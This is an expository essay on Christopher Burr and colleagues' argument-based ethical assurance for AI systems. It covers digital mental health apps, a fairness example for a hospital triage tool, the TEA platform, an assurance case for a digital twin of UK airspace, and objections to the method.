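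Scale is a particular problem in suicide prevention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform screens a million users, of whom 1,000 are at risk. If its tool finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 800 people who are at risk and 49,950 who are not. Fewer than 2% of the warnings would be correct. This might be acceptable if the platform only showed flagged users a list of helplines, but it would be much harder to defend if the platform contacted the emergency services, which Facebook's reviewers could do.

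Commercial apps had little evidence behind them. Burr and his co-authors cite an evaluation of mental health apps in which about a third claimed to improve symptoms or mood, but only two apps gave details of direct evidence. An app that claims to treat a disease is likely to count as a medical device and attract regulators' attention, but one that offers to "boost mood" might not.

Burr and colleagues want a human to remain responsible for judging whether someone is ill. They suggest that public health bodies gather evidence on the risks of commercial tools and use it to press developers to cooperate. They also propose that app stores require a health authority's review before a developer can upload a health-related app. This would slow releases, but it would catch products whose developers now avoid scrutiny by describing them in carefully chosen words. It would do less about the software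 that employers, universities and banks buy directly or build themselves, because much of that never passes through an app store.

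## Ethical assurance at the Alan Turing Institute

Burr and his colleagues had suggested that a health authority review digital psychiatry apps before their release. At the Turing, Burr began to work on what developers should submit for such a review. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) proposed that the makers of an AI system should use an assurance case to argue that it is fair, explainable or otherwise ethically acceptable. David Leslie had written the Turing's 2019 guide to AI ethics for the public sector.

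Engineers in hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power already built assurance cases about safety, known as safety cases. They call the practice argument-based assurance. Burr and Leslie wanted to extend it because a safe system can still do harm in other ways. For example, a power station can run safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings.

### Why principles and audits were not enough

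By 2021 many researchers were trying to put general principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, into practice. Burr and Leslie defend such principles against the charge that they are too vague to be useful, but agree that no principle settles what to do by itself. A principle gives a team a reason to act, which other reasons can outweigh, and the team has to work out what the principle requires in each project. Respect for autonomy, for example, requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that assesses people with mental disorders.

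Other researchers had designed standard documents, such as datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model's purpose and performance. Burr and Leslie think these are useful but "nowhere near enough", because change has to start in a team's everyday work. Audits also come too late, since a team may have already spent months building a model on data that leaves out some of the people it will affect.

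They object to relying on these tools alone. In an assurance case, the same documents serve as evidence, and a single equality impact assessment might support several claims.

Burr and Leslie define ethical assurance as a process of using structured argument to give "reviewable assurance" that the available evidence warrants a set of claims about a system's ethical properties. In choosing the word "reviewable", they had in mind the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that trust is feasible only where people can check one another's claims. They therefore want outsiders to question an assurance case and the team to keep revising it.

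### A hospital triage tool

Burr and Leslie illustrate the method with an imaginary hospital tool. The tool uses incoming patients' symptoms and measurements to predict who is likely to get worse, and advises staff accordingly.

The team might start with the goal "this tool is fair", but that leaves open what fairness means. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients from one district will deteriorate, and 10 of 100 from another. A perfectly accurate tool would flag 20 patients in the first district and 10 in the second. This is fair if everyone who will deteriorate should have the same chance of being noticed, but unfair if the tool should flag the same share of each group. To flag 15 in each district, it would have to miss five patients in the first and raise five false alarms in the second.

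Burr and Leslie's better version of the goal names the system, the setting and the ethical aim, and the team then defines the aim in a supporting note. The rest of the argument has three kinds of parts:

| Part | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | The overall conclusion | Healthcare professionals' use of the tool in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity |
| Property claim | A narrower claim about the system, or about how the team built it, that supports the goal | The model's outputs are fair because the team trained it with a constraint on how differently it treats groups |
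| Evidence | A document or result that supports a property claim | The results of training with that constraint |
| Warrant | The reason why the evidence supports the claim | A representative group of stakeholders and experts chose this constraint as the best fit for the project's idea of fairness |

The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Someone who hears a knock may conclude that a friend is probably at the door, but the knock supports that conclusion only if the friend is due at that time. In the same way, good test results don't show that a model is fair if the team tested for the wrong kind of fairness. Writing down the warrant gives critics a specific assumption to challenge.

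Teams build the argument by repeatedly reflecting, acting and justifying, starting when they plan the project and continuing after they release the system. When reflecting, they ask what could stop them from reaching the goal. If many local patients have poor working conditions, for example, they check whether the model includes anything that measures this. If it doesn't, they act by changing their plans for collecting data. They might also ask clinicians and social care workers whether the records under-represent people who struggle to see a doctor. They then justify their claims by linking them to the results of this work.

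The cycle starts again when circumstances change, for example when the model becomes less accurate because patients no longer resemble those in the training data. Early reflection may also persuade the team to abandon the project, which is much easier before the team has built anything.

### From templates to a platform

The grant that supported the 2021 paper also funded Burr's project on digital mental healthcare. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*, the project team held events with stakeholders in 2022 and developed two argument patterns, which are reusable templates for assurance cases. The fairness pattern covers bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. The explainability pattern includes informed and autonomous decision-making, so a technical account of how a model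 works is not enough to satisfy it. The project also led to a policy report and prototype software.

In 2023 Burr's team worked on digital healthcare with Ibrahim Habli, Zoe Porter and others at York. In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) give an example of why fairness needs its own argument. A diagnostic tool can be right about 98 of 100 patients and still fail everyone from a particular group, if the two errors concern the only two patients from that group.

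One of the project's two case studies is a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) examine it using a map of the fairness questions that arise at each stage of a project. The developers had trained the tool on 42,000 patient records and replaced missing values with averages from other patients. They had also chosen popular algorithms and a software package's default accuracy measures. Kaas and colleagues want the developers to justify each of these choices, though they do not call them unfair. They also consider fairness to clinicians, who might have to monitor the software on top of their other duties or take the blame for its mistakes.

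The second case study is CemrgApp, an open-source program for analysing heart scans. Its developers made six property claims but had evidence for only some of them. They had roughly balanced the training data by sex (42% of the patients were women), but had not yet checked the program's accuracy for other groups, such as elderly people. Burr and his co-authors call this assurance case "clearly incomplete". It was useful mainly as a list of the work still to do, and as training for a team that had never built an assurance case.

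These projects also shaped the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, free open-source software that the Turing developed with York. It guides users through building an assurance case, which it displays as a diagram. Users can start from a template, publish their case and comment on other people's. A companion database, TEA Techniques, lists methods for producing evidence.

From 2024 the digital twins project developed the platform further and applied it to the Gemini Principles, a British set of principles for digital twins. According to the Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins*, the project's report includes a community survey and case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and from a research project on cardiovascular twins.

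There is little evidence of wider uptake. The government's online collection of assurance techniques includes the Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, but the platform's developers supplied that entry. Burr's team has used its model of the project lifecycle, which is only one part of the method, in work with the Ministry of Justice and the Office for Artificial Intelligence. Most of the worked examples come from the Turing or its partners. They show that teams can use the method with help from its designers, but they are weak evidence that others would choose it.

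### Assuring a digital twin of UK airspace

The assurance case for Project Bluebird's digital twin is the most detailed of these examples. Keane and colleagues set the goal of showing that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". They use "accuracy" to mean how closely the twin matches recorded data, and "fidelity" to mean how realistic it is, including whether it leaves out anything important or breaks physical laws.

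Six notes define the goal's terms. The twin covers the airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet that London Area Control manages, and the artificial airspace in which NATS trains new controllers. It is intended for training and testing AI controllers, not for directing real aircraft, so Keane and colleagues leave safety, security and ethics for a later, larger case.

They divide the argument into four strands, each of which depends on the one before:

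1. **Data:** the twin's radar, weather, flight-plan and other data are accurate and complete enough.
2. **Virtual environment:** the twin represents and replays those data correctly.
3. **Trajectory prediction:** the twin predicts realistically how aircraft will move.
4. **AI controllers:** they receive correct information from the twin, and human experts can measure their performance and understand their plans.

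The third strand matters because an AI controller may give an instruction that no human gave on the day. The recorded flight then no longer shows where the aircraft would have gone, so the twin has to predict it. The industry's standard model, BADA, gives a single path for each aircraft type, but real flights vary with weight, weather and the pilot's timing. The twin keeps BADA's physics and adds corrections learned from past flights. It can produce the most likely path or a range of possible ones.

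Keane and colleagues make three main property claims about these predictions. Some of the results come from a companion paper, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026).

| Property claim | Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin matches the training college's simulator | Replay 31 exercises and compare aircraft positions every six seconds | Errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally | Average errors within both limits in all 31 |
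| Its most likely paths match real flights | Predict a week of Boeing 737-800 descents | Smaller errors than BADA's | Airspeed error 27% lower, descent-rate error 44% lower |
| Its range of paths matches real variation | Compare simulated and real Boeing 737-800 descents | None fixed | Distributions of descent times differ by 31.8 seconds on one measure |

The evidence for the first claim is the easiest to interpret. Instructors at the college suggested the limits, which are half the usual separation of 1,000 feet or five nautical miles between aircraft. But Pepper and colleagues averaged the errors across aircraft, moments and repeated runs. The average can be small even when a few aircraft are in badly wrong positions, which is presumably why Keane and colleagues also plan to look at the largest error on each path.

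On the second claim, the twin's average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish that the twin's descent rates are accurate enough for training an AI controller. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and the model's training data came from July to September of that year, so the result is weak evidence of how well the twin would predict flights in winter or in 2026.

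The third claim is harder to judge. The 31.8 seconds is a Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the simulated descent times would have to shift to match the real distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, which means that the share of simulated descents finished by any given time differed from the real share by at most about 16 percentage points.

Keane and colleagues set no threshold for either measure, because BADA produces only one path and so offers no benchmark. For now they judge by whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of their model do better. They are candid about this, but they leave "sufficient" undefined, and their argument needs a definition.

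The researchers were able to be stricter about one part of the second strand, in which the language model GPT-5 writes practice scenarios on request. They require a score of 100% on basic tests, such as whether a scenario has the requested number of aircraft. GPT-5 reached that score once they let it correct its mistakes in response to automated feedback. For more complicated requests, they plan to have human controllers rate the results.

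Keane and colleagues say they "do not yet claim" to have assured the twin, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still need. They planned a workshop for March 2026 to get the views of regulators and other experts. The twin was already in use in 2025, when, Pepper and colleagues report, human assessors twice tested AI controllers in it. One controller was unsatisfactory in all four areas of competence in January, but satisfactory in three by August. Keane and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can fully assure the twin separately from the AI controllers, since the two might behave unexpectedly in combination.

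### Objections to assurance cases

The airspace case took specialists from two organisations and is still unfinished, so it is unclear whether a small company or a local council could manage one. The platform's developers accept that a good case may need a lot of time and staff. Burr and colleagues cite a study by Liberati and colleagues, who found that safety cases at several healthcare sites gave teams a broader view of risk but took a long time and required scarce skills. Burr and Leslie argue that much of the evidence comes from work that teams have to do anyway, that templates save effort and that low-risk projects need only a brief record of their reflections. This would reduce the work, but it relies on teams to judge their own risks correctly before they have looked at them closely.

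A more serious worry is that teams will build arguments to confirm what they already believe. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The Assurance Case Working Group, which publishes guidance on writing assurance cases, also concedes that they usually contain arguments for only one side.

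Burr and Leslie blame the Nimrod failure partly on an organisation that treated the safety case as paperwork. They argue that ethical assurance is harder to abuse because critics can inspect the whole argument and point out what is missing. Burr and colleagues add that teams should offer reasons that others could accept in public debate, and endorse the Working Group's advice to discuss counter-evidence.

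These replies work best for teams that want criticism. A company can keep its assurance case private, and even a published one may leave out evidence that only insiders know about. Burr and Leslie suggest giving independent auditors access to evidence that a team cannot make public. That would help if the auditors could choose what to see, and if someone other than the company appointed them. Burr and Leslie also suggest that when several firms build parts of one system, contracts should make each firm legally responsible for its own claims.

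Critics may also doubt that a team can assure fairness when people disagree about what it is. Kaas and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Each side used a different measure of fairness, and a program often can't satisfy both.

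Burr and his co-authors want developers to say which measure they chose and why, so that the people affected can object, but they do not claim that an assurance case can settle such disputes. Burr and Leslie consider it a strength that new evidence or a good objection can overturn any ethical assurance case, because nobody can foresee all of a technology's effects. The developer of COMPAS kept its reasons private, and publishing them would have improved the debate. But when reasonable people disagree, somebody still has to decide, and the method has no rule for who that should be.

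The largest gap is the lack of evidence that assurance cases improve outcomes. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that the question is unresolved even for safety cases, and cite two reasons from Mark Sujan and Habli: catastrophes such as plane crashes are too rare to provide good statistics, and industries build safety cases in such different ways that it is hard to tell which features help. Burr and colleagues say that studies are even scarcer for ethical goals because the approach is so new.

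Fairness should be easier to study than air safety in one respect, though, because a triage tool makes thousands of predictions a year and its errors are far more common than plane crashes. Researchers could ask some development teams to build assurance cases and others to follow their usual process, then compare how often the finished tools make errors for different groups of patients.
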